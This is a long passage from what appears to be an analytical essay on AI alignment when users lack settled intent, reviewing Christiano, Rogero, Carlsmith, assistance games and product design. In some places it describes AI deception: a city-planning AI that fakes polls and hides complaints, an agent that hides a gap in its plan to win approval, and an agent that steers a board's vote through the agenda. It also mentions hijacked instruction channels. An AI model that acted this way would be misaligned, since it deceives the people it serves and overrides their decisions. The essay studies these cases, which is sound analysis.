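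Suppose the under-25 rule in the charity's plan does some harm, perhaps by turning away the people who most need help. Whether the plan counts as misaligned depends on why the agent chose the rule. If the agent relied on an out-of-date web page that described the charity as a youth organisation, it made a mistake. But if it had learned to fill every gap because raters consistently preferred complete plans to plans with open questions, the cause would lie in its training. Under OpenAI's rulebook, a model should not privately decide what someone really wants. A developer with a similar rule would not endorse this habit, so the plan would count as misaligned.

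This notion of misalignment is wider than Christiano's because a habit can qualify without anything we would normally call a motive. It is narrower in other ways, because it requires harm and measures the AI against the developer's intent. A user's indecision therefore matters only if the developer has a view on how the model should treat undecided users.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their research plan because they think that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, can deal with most of them, and that mistakes alone are unlikely to cause severe harm. That is a good reason to set the power line case aside in a plan about catastrophes. This reasoning fits unformed intent less well, because they trace mistakes to a lack of capability or information, and the director has not made the decision, so no one has that information.

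Shah and colleagues also give the example of an AI that helps plan a city. It believes that every neighbourhood should have the same layout. It knows that most people would dislike this, but reasons that they would agree if they knew better, so it fakes opinion polls and hides complaints. Shah and colleagues class this as misalignment. The case is easier than the charity's because the residents have views that the AI overrides.

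### Does anybody have an intent to follow?

In *Intent alignment seems incoherent* (2025), Joe Rogero disputes the assumption that there is something for an intent-aligned AI to follow. He is responding to the hope that developers could build an AI that roughly does what they intend and then use it for alignment research, without first solving the harder problem of giving it good values.

The argument starts from the ambiguity of ordinary language. Given an unclear instruction, an AI must either rely on its own judgement or ask. If it asks, the answer will also be in ordinary language and also ambiguous, so eventually it must judge for itself. Instructions can also conflict. For example, developers want code that runs fast and is easy to maintain, but they rarely say how much of one they would give up for the other. To judge as they would want, the AI needs a good model of what they would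 endorse, including in situations they have never considered.

Rogero adds that reading the developers' minds would not solve this, because the AI would find conflicting priorities. An AI that always resolved these conflicts correctly would in effect have worked out the developers' coherent extrapolated volition, meaning what they would want if they knew more and had thought it through. An AI that fell short of this would eventually diverge from what its developers want. So, for Rogero, intent alignment either fails or requires solving the hard problem it was meant to avoid.

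Herd replied by agreeing that people have few long-term intentions, so aligning an AI with those intentions makes little sense unless it means following a person's intent only where it exists. But Herd was defending the more modest aim of following what a particular person wants in the short term, or roughly, carrying out instructions as that person meant them. This aim seemed coherent to Herd, though not free of problems.

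Rogero was not convinced that a short horizon helps. Suppose a rogue programmer takes over the channel that carries the AI's instructions. If the AI obeys, it is following the channel rather than its developers' intent. If it sees through the trick, it must have a detailed picture of the real people behind the channel and what they want. Rogero found such an AI hard to distinguish from one that shares people's long-term aims, or from one that understands the world dangerously well without sharing them.

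Rogero is right that every instruction needs interpreting, but not every interpretation needs a complete account of the principal's values. Human assistants routinely interpret vague requests from inconsistent managers. The charity's agent can work out that "plan" means a document and not a party without knowing what the director thinks about justice. The hijacked channel is also mainly a problem of identifying the principal, and a bank clerk can refuse a forged cheque without knowing the customer's long-term goals.

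Rogero could answer that this is fine for clerks, but that a far more capable AI will meet stranger situations and small errors of interpretation will matter more. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write Claude's constitution, responded to similar worries in a 2025 essay mainly about a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith accepts that an AI with slightly wrong long-term goals could produce a nearly worthless future if it pursued them hard enough. But he argues that an AI that safely follows instructions can tolerate more error. Its most important task is to refuse to deceive people, resist correction or seize power, and it can do this without sharing all of their aims. Carlsmith compares it to an image classifier that recognizes cats in a rather inhuman way but still labels enough pictures correctly to be useful.

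Relying on AI systems to refuse power still seems extremely dangerous to Carlsmith when those systems are smarter than people and have strange motives. But if he is right about tolerance for error, Rogero's choice between perfect understanding and breakdown leaves out a large middle ground, where an AI often misreads people but lets them correct it.

That is more reassuring about takeover than about the grants plan. People can correct an AI only when they notice something is wrong, and the director was pleased with the plan, so had no reason to correct it. An agent could accept every correction and still keep making decisions for people who never realised they had a decision to make.

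### Which premises survive

Christiano's definition is worth keeping because it identifies a real danger that deserves a name. He is also right that an AI can have the right motive and still get things wrong, as the apples example shows.

The claim that a well-meaning AI mishandles unsettled requests only through ignorance or lack of skill is weaker than it looks. Consider how three agents might have arrived at the same under-25 rule:

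- An agent reads about the charity's work with young people and wrongly concludes that the director has already chosen them.
- An agent sees that the director is undecided, knows from experience that this director thinks best with a draft to react to, and labels the rule as a placeholder.
- An agent sees that the director is undecided but hides the gap, because training has taught it to seek approval and complete plans get more of it.

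The agent that misread the charity's history made the same sort of error as the one that bought apples, and the agent that labelled its guess made no obvious error. But the agent that hid the gap was trying to win approval, so it was misaligned even on Christiano's narrow definition. The director might be equally pleased with all three.

Nobody can rule out alignment failure in a grants plan just because it looks helpful, without knowing why the agent filled the gap. Shah and colleagues mention one tool that might help, a probe, which is a small program trained to detect a particular piece of information in a model's internal activity. Researchers could use one to test whether a model registers that a user is undecided before it answers as though they had decided. If it does, failure to detect the indecision is a poor explanation for the answer.

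The same point weakens Christiano's reason about techniques. A designer needs no alignment research to add a form that asks whom the grants are for. But whether a model mentions a gap or hides it depends partly on what its training rewards, which also concerns researchers who study motives. Unsettled requests therefore need both product design and alignment research.

The unstated assumption that the operator wants something definite holds for parts of most requests. Herd's version follows intent only where it exists. The director did intend the programme to be legal and affordable, but Herd's version still needs a rule for the parts where the director had no intent. "Do what I mean and check" is a sensible start, since it stops the agent from committing the charity to anything without checking first. It works best when the director has an intent but hasn't stated it. If the director is undecided,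 the agent's question could create the intent that the agent then faithfully follows.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives a good reason not to try to avoid the difficulty by judging the plan after the director knows how it turned out. Unless we fix the relevant intention beforehand, people can describe almost any harmful result as unintended. If a trustee complains about the under-25 rule, the director can truthfully say, "I never intended that." But the director never intended anything else either, so the denial is no evidence that the agent disobeyed.

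### Three board members and three programmes

So far the principal has been one person. Suppose instead that the charity's three board members will choose the recipients by majority vote. They are considering young people, older people who live alone, and unpaid carers. All three have thought hard about it, and each has a complete and consistent ranking:

| Board member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
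|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Young people | Older people | Carers |
| Ben | Older people | Carers | Young people |
| Cleo | Carers | Young people | Older people |

The chair tells the agent to plan whichever programme the board wants. The agent compares the programmes two at a time to find out which one that is.

- **Young people against older people:** Ana and Cleo prefer young people and Ben prefers older people, so young people win 2–1.
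- **Older people against carers:** Ana and Ben prefer older people and Cleo prefers carers, so older people win 2–1.
- **Carers against young people:** Ben and Cleo prefer carers and Ana prefers young people, so carers win 2–1.

The board prefers young people to older people, older people to carers, and carers to young people. Whichever programme the agent plans, two of the three members prefer the same alternative. The Marquis de Condorcet described cycles like this in the eighteenth century.

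Other methods of counting don't help. If the members vote only for their first choices, each programme gets one vote. If a first choice earns two points, a second choice one and a third none, each gets three points.

If the board holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining programme, the order decides the result. Young people beat older people, older people beat carers, and carers beat young people, so the programme that sits out the first vote always wins. An agent that draws up the agenda can therefore choose the recipients while appearing only to organise the meeting.

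The board's preferences are inconsistent even though each member's are formed and consistent, somewhat like those of the student who preferred one bet but put a higher price on the other. "What H wants" therefore does not identify a programme when H is the board. Asking the members more about their rankings would not help, because the agent already knows the rankings. Christiano's apples example does not help either, because the agent is not mistaken about what the board wants.

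Three members can each rank three programmes in six ways, which gives 216 combinations, and only 12 of them produce such a cycle. If members ranked at random, about one board in 18 would have a cycle. Real boards do not rank at random, and shared opinions can rule cycles out. For example, there would be no cycle if everyone agreed that carers should not come last.

Ordinary disagreement is much more common, and current models have some trouble with it. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that developers normally train models on conversations with a single user. They gave 26 models instructions from several people at once, such as a chief executive who wants to halt a project and an engineer who wants to continue it. Nearly all the models followed instructions less accurately when the instructions conflicted. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell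 from 86% to 62%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from about 94% to 87%. The strongest model overall, GLM-5.3, fell only from about 94% to 91%.

These conflicts had correct answers because Yang and colleagues gave each person a level of authority, and the higher level won. They warn that they fixed the ranking for the test and are not recommending it. In their general formula, an agent scores how well each option serves each person, multiplies each score by that person's weight, which someone else has to supply, and picks the option with the highest total. Because the three board members have equal authority, the formula returns the same three-way tie if the scores come only from their rankings.

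The board could break the tie by scoring how strongly each member feels, but it would first have to agree on how to compare Ana's enthusiasm with Ben's. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining preferences to future work. Herd lists conflicting instructions within a group as an open question, and Shah and colleagues would treat most harm from such conflicts as a structural risk rather than misalignment.

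An agent that only follows instructions can reasonably treat the board as having given no instruction about recipients until the board passes a resolution. It can show the members the cycle and ask how they want to break it, for example by giving the chair a casting vote, drawing lots or splitting the money. If the agent instead picks a voting order and reports the winner as the board's choice, it has made that decision for them.

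## What formal models of assistance assume about the user

Christiano left alignment researchers to define "what H wants" in a form that could guide an AI's behaviour. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already offered a mathematical answer. It describes a game, now usually called an assistance game, between a person and a robot, which could be any AI agent. The game represents what the person wants as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to everything that could happen.

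### How an assistance game works

The game runs as follows:

1. Chance picks a reward function. Both players know which ones were possible and how likely each was.
2. The person sees which one chance picked, but the robot does not.
3. Both players see the current state of the world, and each chooses an action.
4. Both score the same reward, which depends on the person's reward function.
5. Each player sees what the other did, the world changes, and they choose again.

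The aim is to find a pair of strategies, one for each player, that maximises their expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

The robot has no goals of its own, because its score is the person's score. A robot that watches somebody in the morning should learn that the person wants coffee, but it should not start seeking coffee for itself. The robot has a reason to learn what the person likes, and the person has a reason to teach it.

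Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use office supplies to illustrate how a person can teach a robot. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00, so a person working alone would make two staples. But a robot that sees two staples will make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that sees one of each will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should make one of each, giving up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later.

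Someone who has not decided how much they value paperclips has no right move in this game. If they make one of each because they can't choose, the robot will conclude that they value the two almost equally and make 50 of each with some confidence.

The assumption that the person knows the reward function also makes the game much easier to solve. The reward function is the only thing the person knows and the robot doesn't, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could convert the two-player game into a planning problem for a single agent. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) uses the person's full knowledge to speed up the calculation further, and can then drop the assumption that the person acts rationally. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the approach to about 10<sup>400</sup> possible reward functions,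 but the person still acts knowing which one is real. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), only the human observes the objective as well.

### Ask, act or offer a sample

The same assumption affects when an assistant should ask a question. In Christiano's apples example, suppose the assistant is 70% sure that its user wants apples, a wrong purchase loses 10 points, and asking a question loses *c* points but always gets a correct answer. Buying apples without asking loses 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average, so the assistant should ask whenever *c* is below 3.

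Now suppose the user has a settled preference only with probability *q*, and that the 70% applies only if they do. A user with no preference might still answer "oranges" just to be polite, but the assistant would gain nothing by acting on that answer. Asking then saves 3 points with probability *q*, so it is worthwhile only if 3*q* is greater than *c*. If *q* is 0.2 and *c* is 1, asking saves 0.6 points on average but loses 1, so the assistant should not ask.

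This leaves out the chance that a question starts the user thinking, as it might with the charity's director. If that is worth *v* points to an undecided user, asking is worthwhile when 3*q* + (1 − *q*)*v* is greater than *c*. With the same numbers, *v* has to be more than 0.5 for asking to be worthwhile. But *v* could also be negative, if the user answers hastily and then feels bound by the answer.

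Offering a taste of each fruit may work better. If the undecided user has never tried either one and is equally likely to prefer apples or oranges after tasting them, buying apples without a tasting would lose that user 5 points on average. Samples avoid that loss, and a user who already has a favourite can point to it. Across both kinds of user, samples save an average of 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.6 points, so they are worth offering even if their penalty is four times that of the question.

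The original assistance game can't produce this result. The user sees the reward function before the game starts, so they learn nothing about what they like from tasting orange. To account for the value of samples, we have to hide the reward function from both players and let the user learn about it through experience.

Even a user with a definite goal can't always answer a question about it. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, imagine a user who asks a household robot for tea and gets it made with poor leaves from the bottom of the cupboard. Asking "Is that all you want?" would not have helped, because it had not occurred to the user that the robot might use those leaves. In their method, the robot works out what would result if it did the job the way the user expects, then asks about parts of that result.

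*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, by Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, describes a tourist who asks the way to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to walk through the city centre, which they want to see. The agent lists places that the tourist might think every route must pass through, then finds the fewest questions needed to settle which ones matter. Tulli and colleagues assume that the user always answers correctly, and think this reasonable in most simple cases. That seems fair for the tourist, who knows whether they want to see the city centre. Both methods deal with unspoken intent, so neither would help the charity's director, who has no hidden answer to uncover.

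### When a robot should disobey

People who know what they want can still give bad orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) points out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident.

In this model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot decides whether to obey each one. The person knows the reward function but is "noisily rational", which means they choose better orders more often than worse ones and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the reward function, then takes the action it expects to earn the most reward.

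Milli and colleagues proved that this robot is expected to do at least as well as one that always obeys, and that it does better overall unless the person is perfectly rational. Suppose somebody orders coffee on 19 mornings and tea on the twentieth. If the robot accounts for this person sometimes pressing the wrong button, it may be right to bring coffee. As the robot learns more, it ends up obeying only the orders that are best for the person. The potential benefit of disobeying is greatest with people who make many mistakes, but the robot also learns more slowly from them.

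The theorem holds only if the robot's model of the person is right. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues removed some things the person cared about from the robot's model. The robot then disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant considerations did much less harm, and made the robot more obedient. They suggest that a robot should obey at first while checking whether its model can account for each order, and go on obeying if it often can't. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

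That is sensible advice, but the proof does not cover someone whose preferences are changing. The reward function in this model never changes, so the robot treats every order as evidence about the same fixed preference. If the coffee drinker no longer likes coffee, the robot cannot tell the twentieth order from a slip. When the charity's director asks on Thursday for a programme for older people, a robot with months of orders about young people may also conclude that the request is a mistake.

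The result about missing considerations is more useful here. Milli and colleagues meant things the person cares about but the robot has overlooked. The director had also overlooked loneliness before visiting the lunch club. If an order makes no sense to the robot, the person may have just discovered something that matters to them, which is another reason to obey and perhaps to ask about it.

### Helping someone who is still learning

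*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) models a user who, like the robot, doesn't know the rewards at first. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone chooses repeatedly between options, like slot machines with different odds, and has to learn which one gives the best reward. In the assisted version, the user requests an option, the robot provides it or picks another, and the user finds out how good the result was. The robot sees the requests but never the rewards.

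Suppose you are trying out different ways of arranging your desk. A robot designed to assume you already know what you like will treat your early experiments as firm preferences, while one designed to account for your learning can show you arrangements you hadn't thought of.

If the user already knows the best option and makes only random mistakes, the robot can provide whatever the user has requested most often. Chan and colleagues proved that its total expected losses will stay below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. But the same strategy can fail permanently with someone who is still learning. Suppose the charity first tries a programme for young people, which goes fairly well. The director asks for it again because it is the best so far, and the agent provides it because the director keeps asking. They may never find out that a programme for older people would have gone better.

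To avoid this, the robot can occasionally provide each option as a sample, whether or not the person asked for it, and do so less often over time. Otherwise, it provides the most requested option. Chan and colleagues proved that, with these samples, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, provided that the person most often asks for whatever has worked best so far.

They also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds, with each round earning one point or none. The robot either correctly modeled how the user was learning or wrongly assumed that the user already knew the best option. The table shows how many points each robot added, compared with leaving the user alone.

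| How the simulated user chose | Robot with the correct model | Robot that assumed the user already knew |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usually the best option so far, sometimes a random one | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| The same option after a success, another after a failure | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Each option as often as it seemed likely to be the best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Options that might still turn out very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
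| A nearly optimal learning strategy | −0.71 | −1.50 |

When the robot wrongly assumed that users knew what they wanted, they usually did worse with its help than without it. The nearly optimal learner needed no help, and Chan and colleagues attribute the small loss in that case to their approximate training method.

The user who switched after every failure learned poorly alone but gained the most from help. The robot could tell from each request whether the last option had succeeded, so it could do the learning. Chan and colleagues proved more generally that a robot can't reliably find the best option unless the user's requests carry enough information about it, so a director who politely accepts every plan is hard to help.

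In another version, the robot chose in each round whether to act or let the user act. Without being programmed to do so, it learned to try out the options for the user, watch what the user chose, and then stick with the apparent favourite. A robot trained with users who already knew their preferences skipped the first step.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they used simple strategies in place of real people and assumed that earlier choices don't affect later ones. A more important limit for the director is that each option's average reward is fixed before the game starts. The user doesn't know what they like, but there is a fact about it to discover. That is plausible for oranges and perhaps for desks. But if the director finds a pilot scheme for young people and one for older people equally moving, nothing in the model determines what to do next.

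### What a learner's choices reveal

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an AI can discover about a person's preferences just by watching that person learn. In one example, a user of a film service tries many genres before realising that they like thrillers most.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues first assume only that the user eventually does about as well, on average, as someone who had known the best option all along. An AI can then predict a good choice by copying whatever the user did last, but it can't work out how much the user likes the other options. Someone who watches only thrillers might like every genre equally or hate all the others, and their behaviour would be the same. The researchers prove that no method can tell these cases apart in general.

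This matters when the user's first choice is unavailable. If a funder refuses to pay for work with young people, an agent that has only seen the director choose such work can't infer which group the director would help instead.

The AI can recover the full set of preferences if the user keeps choosing worse options now and then, and chooses the least attractive ones least often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues admit that this much stronger assumption about people doesn't capture the limits of human reasoning, since the user must eventually have a perfect estimate of how good every option is. Like Chan and colleagues, they don't assume that the user already knows the reward, but they keep a fixed reward for the user to learn.

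### Why behaviour can't separate goals from errors

Each of these methods needs an assumption about how people's choices relate to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits a person into a reward function, which represents their goals, and a "planner", which turns those goals into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. Even an observer with an impossibly good record of exactly what the person would do in every situation couldn't work out the goals from it, because for any set of goals, some planner would produce the same behaviour.

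Suppose the charity's director would choose to help young people in every possible situation. At least three explanations fit:

- The director wants to help young people and is good at pursuing goals.
- The director wants *not* to help young people and is so bad at pursuing goals that they always do the opposite.
- The director has no goals at all, and would behave this way whatever they wanted.

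Most people would dismiss the last two explanations as absurd, but Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that could describe it. They showed that explanations like these three are all close to the simplest possible. They also showed that reversing both the goals and the planner in any sensible account of a person produces an account about as simple as the original.

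They also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complicated than these crude ones. For instance, it would have to say how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect seems weaker for wine. They give arguments for this claim but offer it as a conjecture, whereas they prove their results about the crude accounts. Those proofs depend on describing people in a reasonable programming language, since an artificial one could make any account short.

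People still manage to understand each other, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions", such as views about what counts as a mistake, which we can't infer from behaviour alone. Infante and colleagues made a similar point about economists who try to correct people's preferences.

Asking people about their goals doesn't fully solve the problem, because answering a question is also behaviour, and to use the answer we have to assume that people usually say what they want. This assumption is good for the tourist but poor for someone who makes up an answer to be polite. A language model can probably learn many of our shared assumptions from what people have written about each other, but its builders must then assume that those writers were usually right.

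The theorem shows that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether people have goals, since "no goals at all" fits their recorded behaviour as well as any other explanation. It doesn't show that people lack goals. An agent therefore can't establish that the director is undecided just by collecting more of the director's past decisions.

### Preferences that change or conflict

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), the user's preference changes every round. The user sees each new preference, and the assistant sees only what the user does. The two start with no shared language, so they have to learn how to signal to each other. The paper gives efficient methods that, over time, average at least about 63% of the score of the best fixed pair of strategies. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a higher percentage,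 under a standard assumption about which problems computers can solve quickly.

These guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed in advance, and they fail if an opponent can choose each preference after seeing how the players have behaved so far. For example, in one game there are three possible preferences, the user can send only two signals, and the players score a point whenever the assistant guesses the preference correctly. In hindsight, there is always a fixed strategy that would have scored in at least two thirds of the rounds. But the opponent can keep the players' expected score to half a point or less per round, so they fall behind that strategy by at least one point every six rounds on average, however long they play.

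Real users aren't trying to make an assistant fail, but the director's change of mind on Thursday could easily be a response to the plan the agent produced on Monday, and the guarantees don't cover such responses. Some other models let the AI's actions change the user's reward, which raises the question of manipulation.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) models a group whose members want conflicting things. Each person has their own reward function, and the robot maximises the total. People may then misstate their preferences to get their way, and the paper studies whether this becomes less tempting if they have to act on what they claim to want. The charity's board would still need a way to compare how strongly its members feel. It also might not agree to maximise the total, which the model takes as given.

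Conflicts within one person are harder for these models to represent. Noisy rationality treats them as random errors, but Lichtenstein and Slovic found that when people contradicted themselves about bets, they mostly did so in the same direction. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) proposes a broader model in which people differ in both their preferences and how well they reason. The person can't identify better options alone, so they send the robot a set of their choices, hoping for good advice. But the robot still uses those choices to estimate the person's utility, which plays the same role as a reward function.

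### Where "what the user wants" has no value

Most of these models cover one of the four conditions, or part of one:

| Model | What it covers | What must already exist |
|---|---|---|
| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues | Unspoken intent | A fixed reward that the user knows |
| Milli and colleagues | Unspoken intent, with some mistaken orders | A fixed reward that the user knows |
| Mechergui and Sreedharan; Tulli and colleagues | Unspoken intent that the user doesn't think to mention | A true goal that the user can recognise |
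| Chan and colleagues; Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Unformed intent, if the user can discover what they like | A fixed reward that the user can learn |
| Ananthakrishnan and colleagues | Changing intent, if the changes don't respond to the interaction | A new preference each round, which the user sees |
| Fickinger and colleagues | Inconsistent intent within a group | A reward for each person and a rule for combining them |

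Assistance games don't account for a person whose wants don't yet add up to a reward function and who wouldn't find one just by trying things. The robot still chooses an action for such a person by averaging each action's reward over the possible reward functions and picking the action with the highest average. That makes sense if one of those functions is correct and the robot doesn't know which, but if none is correct yet, the average doesn't describe anything about the person.

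Suppose the director can't decide whether unemployment or loneliness matters more, and an agent scores three plans under each view:

| Plan | If unemployment matters more | If loneliness matters more |
|---|---:|---:|
| Young people, within budget | 9 | 4 |
| Older people, within budget | 3 | 8 |
| Young people, over budget | 6 | 1 |

The over-budget plan scores lower than the affordable plan for young people on both views, so the agent can safely reject it. To that extent, "do what the director wants" has a definite meaning. But neither of the two remaining plans scores higher than the other on both views, so the phrase doesn't determine which one the agent should choose.

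If the agent gives the two views equal weight, the plan for young people wins by 6.5 to 5.5. If it gives loneliness 60% of the weight, the plans tie at 6. Above 60%, the plan for older people wins. More computing power won't help, because the director has no set weight for the agent to learn. The agent can drop the over-budget plan, show the director the other two, and explain that the choice depends on how much loneliness matters compared with unemployment.

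## The view that unclear requests are a matter for product design

An agent can show the director two plans side by side only if someone has built a screen that fits both. Building one is ordinary design work, like having an online shop show customers their basket before they pay, which nobody considers a solution to an alignment problem. On the product-design view, the grants plan likewise needs better screens and a well-placed question, which product designers already create for a living.

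### Four tests

The view is most convincing for problems that pass four tests:

1. The remedy lies in the interface, so a company can fix the problem without retraining the model.
2. Customers notice the problem and will pay for a product that avoids it.
3. People can see the harm and undo it.
4. The harm falls on the user, who chose the product and can stop using it.

Suppose the director typed the request into a chatbot, which replied with a written plan. A form that first asked whom the grants were for would probably have prevented the problem. The harm is small and falls on the director, who can delete the plan and start again. The case may not pass the second test, because people rarely notice that a chatbot failed to ask a question, although they do notice questions that delay them. The director liked the plan, so a company that looked only at satisfaction scores would conclude that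 the chatbot had done well.

Suppose the director gives an agent access to the charity's bank account and tells it to get the programme running. The agent buys advertisements aimed at young people, opens applications and pays the first ten grants. Designers could help by adding an approval button before each payment. But a grants programme involves hundreds of small decisions, and if each one brings up a pop-up, the director will soon click through them without reading. A designer can't list in advance the few decisions that matter for every task a general-purpose agent might take on. The model therefore has to pick them out, and how well it does so depends partly on its training.

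The agent does worse on the remaining tests too. The director will see money leaving the account, but a bank statement doesn't show the pensioners who never applied. The charity can't get its advertising money back, and it could hardly ask ten young people to return their grants. Much of the harm falls on older people who have never heard of the agent and have no subscription to cancel. (Spending money isn't always this serious. An agent that buys the director a refundable train ticket to the wrong town is much closer to the chatbot.)

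### The gulf of envisioning

Designers have their own explanation for requests like the director's. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) starts from two older ideas. The gulf of execution is the distance between what someone intends and the actions the machine accepts, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of working out what the machine then did. A chatbot narrows the gulf of execution because people can say what they want. But they still have to know what that is and put it in a form that gets a good result. Subramonyam and colleagues call this remaining distance the gulf of envisioning.

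Their example is someone who types "Write a toast for Taylor". A much better prompt would explain that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring, and ask for a warm toast of about five minutes with a joke and some mention of golf. To write that prompt, the person has to do a good part of the planning for the toast.

They divide the gulf into three gaps. In the capability gap, people don't know how to turn a goal into a task that the model can do. In the instruction gap, they don't know how to word the task. In the intentionality gap, they have no standard of their own for judging the result because they skipped the planning. This last gap fits the charity's director best. A person who spent a month writing the plan would have had to choose the recipients, and would notice if a draft had different ones. The director went straight from one line of text to a finished plan and had nothing to compare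 it with.

A first draft can also narrow what people consider afterwards. Subramonyam and colleagues cite research in which people fixed on the first solution they saw and then made only small improvements to it. Subramonyam and colleagues suspect that this happens most to people whose intentions are least developed. The director, for example, might spend a week perfecting the application form for a programme they would have rejected after a little thought.

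Subramonyam and colleagues also acknowledge that much design research has taken people's intentions as given, although forming an intention is the second of seven stages in a standard model of how people use machines. The first assistance games were built on roughly the same assumption, that the person already knew the reward. Designers may still be the right people to work on unclear requests, but they'd be starting on a part of the subject that their field had mostly skipped.

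### What a designer can add

A preview shows what an agent is about to do. This works well for unspoken intent, since a user who wanted the files tidied will stop an agent that proposes to delete them. A preview helps the director less unless it marks the under-25 rule as the agent's own choice, so the agent must keep track of what it was told and what it made up.

Side-by-side options are more promising for unformed intent, because people can often react to examples before they can describe what they want. Subramonyam and colleagues recommend showing several outputs for this reason. They describe Spellburst, a tool for artists who write code, which lays out versions of an artwork as branches that the artist can compare or merge. But the options have to differ in the respect that matters. If both plans were for young people and one had a larger budget, the director would feel they had made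 a choice without having considered who the recipients should be.

A planning step makes the agent list what it intends to do and wait for approval. The user can then correct a short list before the agent does the work, instead of a long document afterwards. Clarifying questions can come even earlier. Subramonyam and colleagues imagine a "prompt prompter", a tool with information about what a task such as writing a screenplay normally involves, which would ask the user for missing details, such as the audience.

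A tool built for one kind of task can rely on a fixed list of questions. Software made for grant-giving charities, for example, would surely ask about eligibility on its first page. A general assistant has no such list, so it has to work out for itself that who can receive a grant matters more than the font on the application form. Most of these remedies need a model that can tell which choices are important and which ones the user has already made. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that narrowing the gulf takes work on both interfaces and how well models understand their users.

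Subramonyam and colleagues also do not show how much the remedies help. They built their account from cognitive science and a close look at existing tools, and they present the recommendations as a starting point.

### What products and rulebooks already do

Companies have adopted several of these ideas. When Subramonyam and colleagues examined ChatGPT, it offered example prompts, a button for generating another answer, and "custom instructions" in which users could describe themselves and the answers they liked. They pointed out that custom instructions require people to foresee what they will want. Since 2025, ChatGPT's deep research feature has often asked a few questions before starting a long search, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has had a mode in which it proposes a plan and changes no files until the user approves. These useful features support the product-design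 view, since companies had commercial reasons to add them. However, people who don't realise that they are undecided have little reason to switch on a planning mode.

The developers' written rules address the same problem through the model's behaviour. Askell and Carlsmith note that waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time when Claude is carrying out a long task on its own, so they suggest that it keep working and make its choices clear and easy to reverse. They also want it to take special care just before a destructive step, when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly told models to offer a safe guess where they could, state their assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. It also told agents to work within an agreed scope, including which side effects were acceptable and when to stop for approval.

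Under either rulebook, the charity's agent could reasonably have drafted a plan straight away, as long as it said at the top of the plan that it had picked the recipients itself. Paying out grants based on the same guess would be much harder to defend.

These rules blur the line between product and alignment. An approval button works the same way with any model, but a rule about when to ask works only if developers train the model to follow it, using the same methods they use to make models honest or willing to accept correction. One could still call this habit a product feature, because customers like it, but "product" would then include work that designers can't finish without the people who train the model.

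The rules also don't settle how ambiguous a request must be before a model should ask about it. "Ask when the request is genuinely ambiguous" and "don't ask more than necessary" are both sensible, but neither document can give that threshold as a number. In practice, the examples and rewards used in training set it, so we have to look at what models do to find out where it is.

### Fourteen models and fifteen candidate tasks

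Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, tested whether models can find out what a user wants before they start work. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information.) Each test runs as follows:

1. The researchers take a complete task, such as buying a particular toy excavator, and have a language model rewrite it as a vague request, such as "I need something to keep him busy".
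2. The model under test talks to a simulated user, played by another language model, for up to 15 turns. The user answers only what the assistant asks.
3. As the conversation brings up relevant details, a further model moves the user's idea closer to the true task.
4. When the assistant decides that it knows enough, it commits to a task and the conversation ends.
5. In a separate thread, the assistant ranks 15 candidate tasks, which are the true one and 14 similar ones. It succeeds if it puts the true task first.

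Guessing would succeed 6.7% of the time. The 14 models were GPT-5.4 in three sizes, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 in five sizes, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1. The table shows their average success at three levels of vagueness.

| Setting | Vague request | Moderately clear | Concrete request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping | 22% | 24% | 28% |
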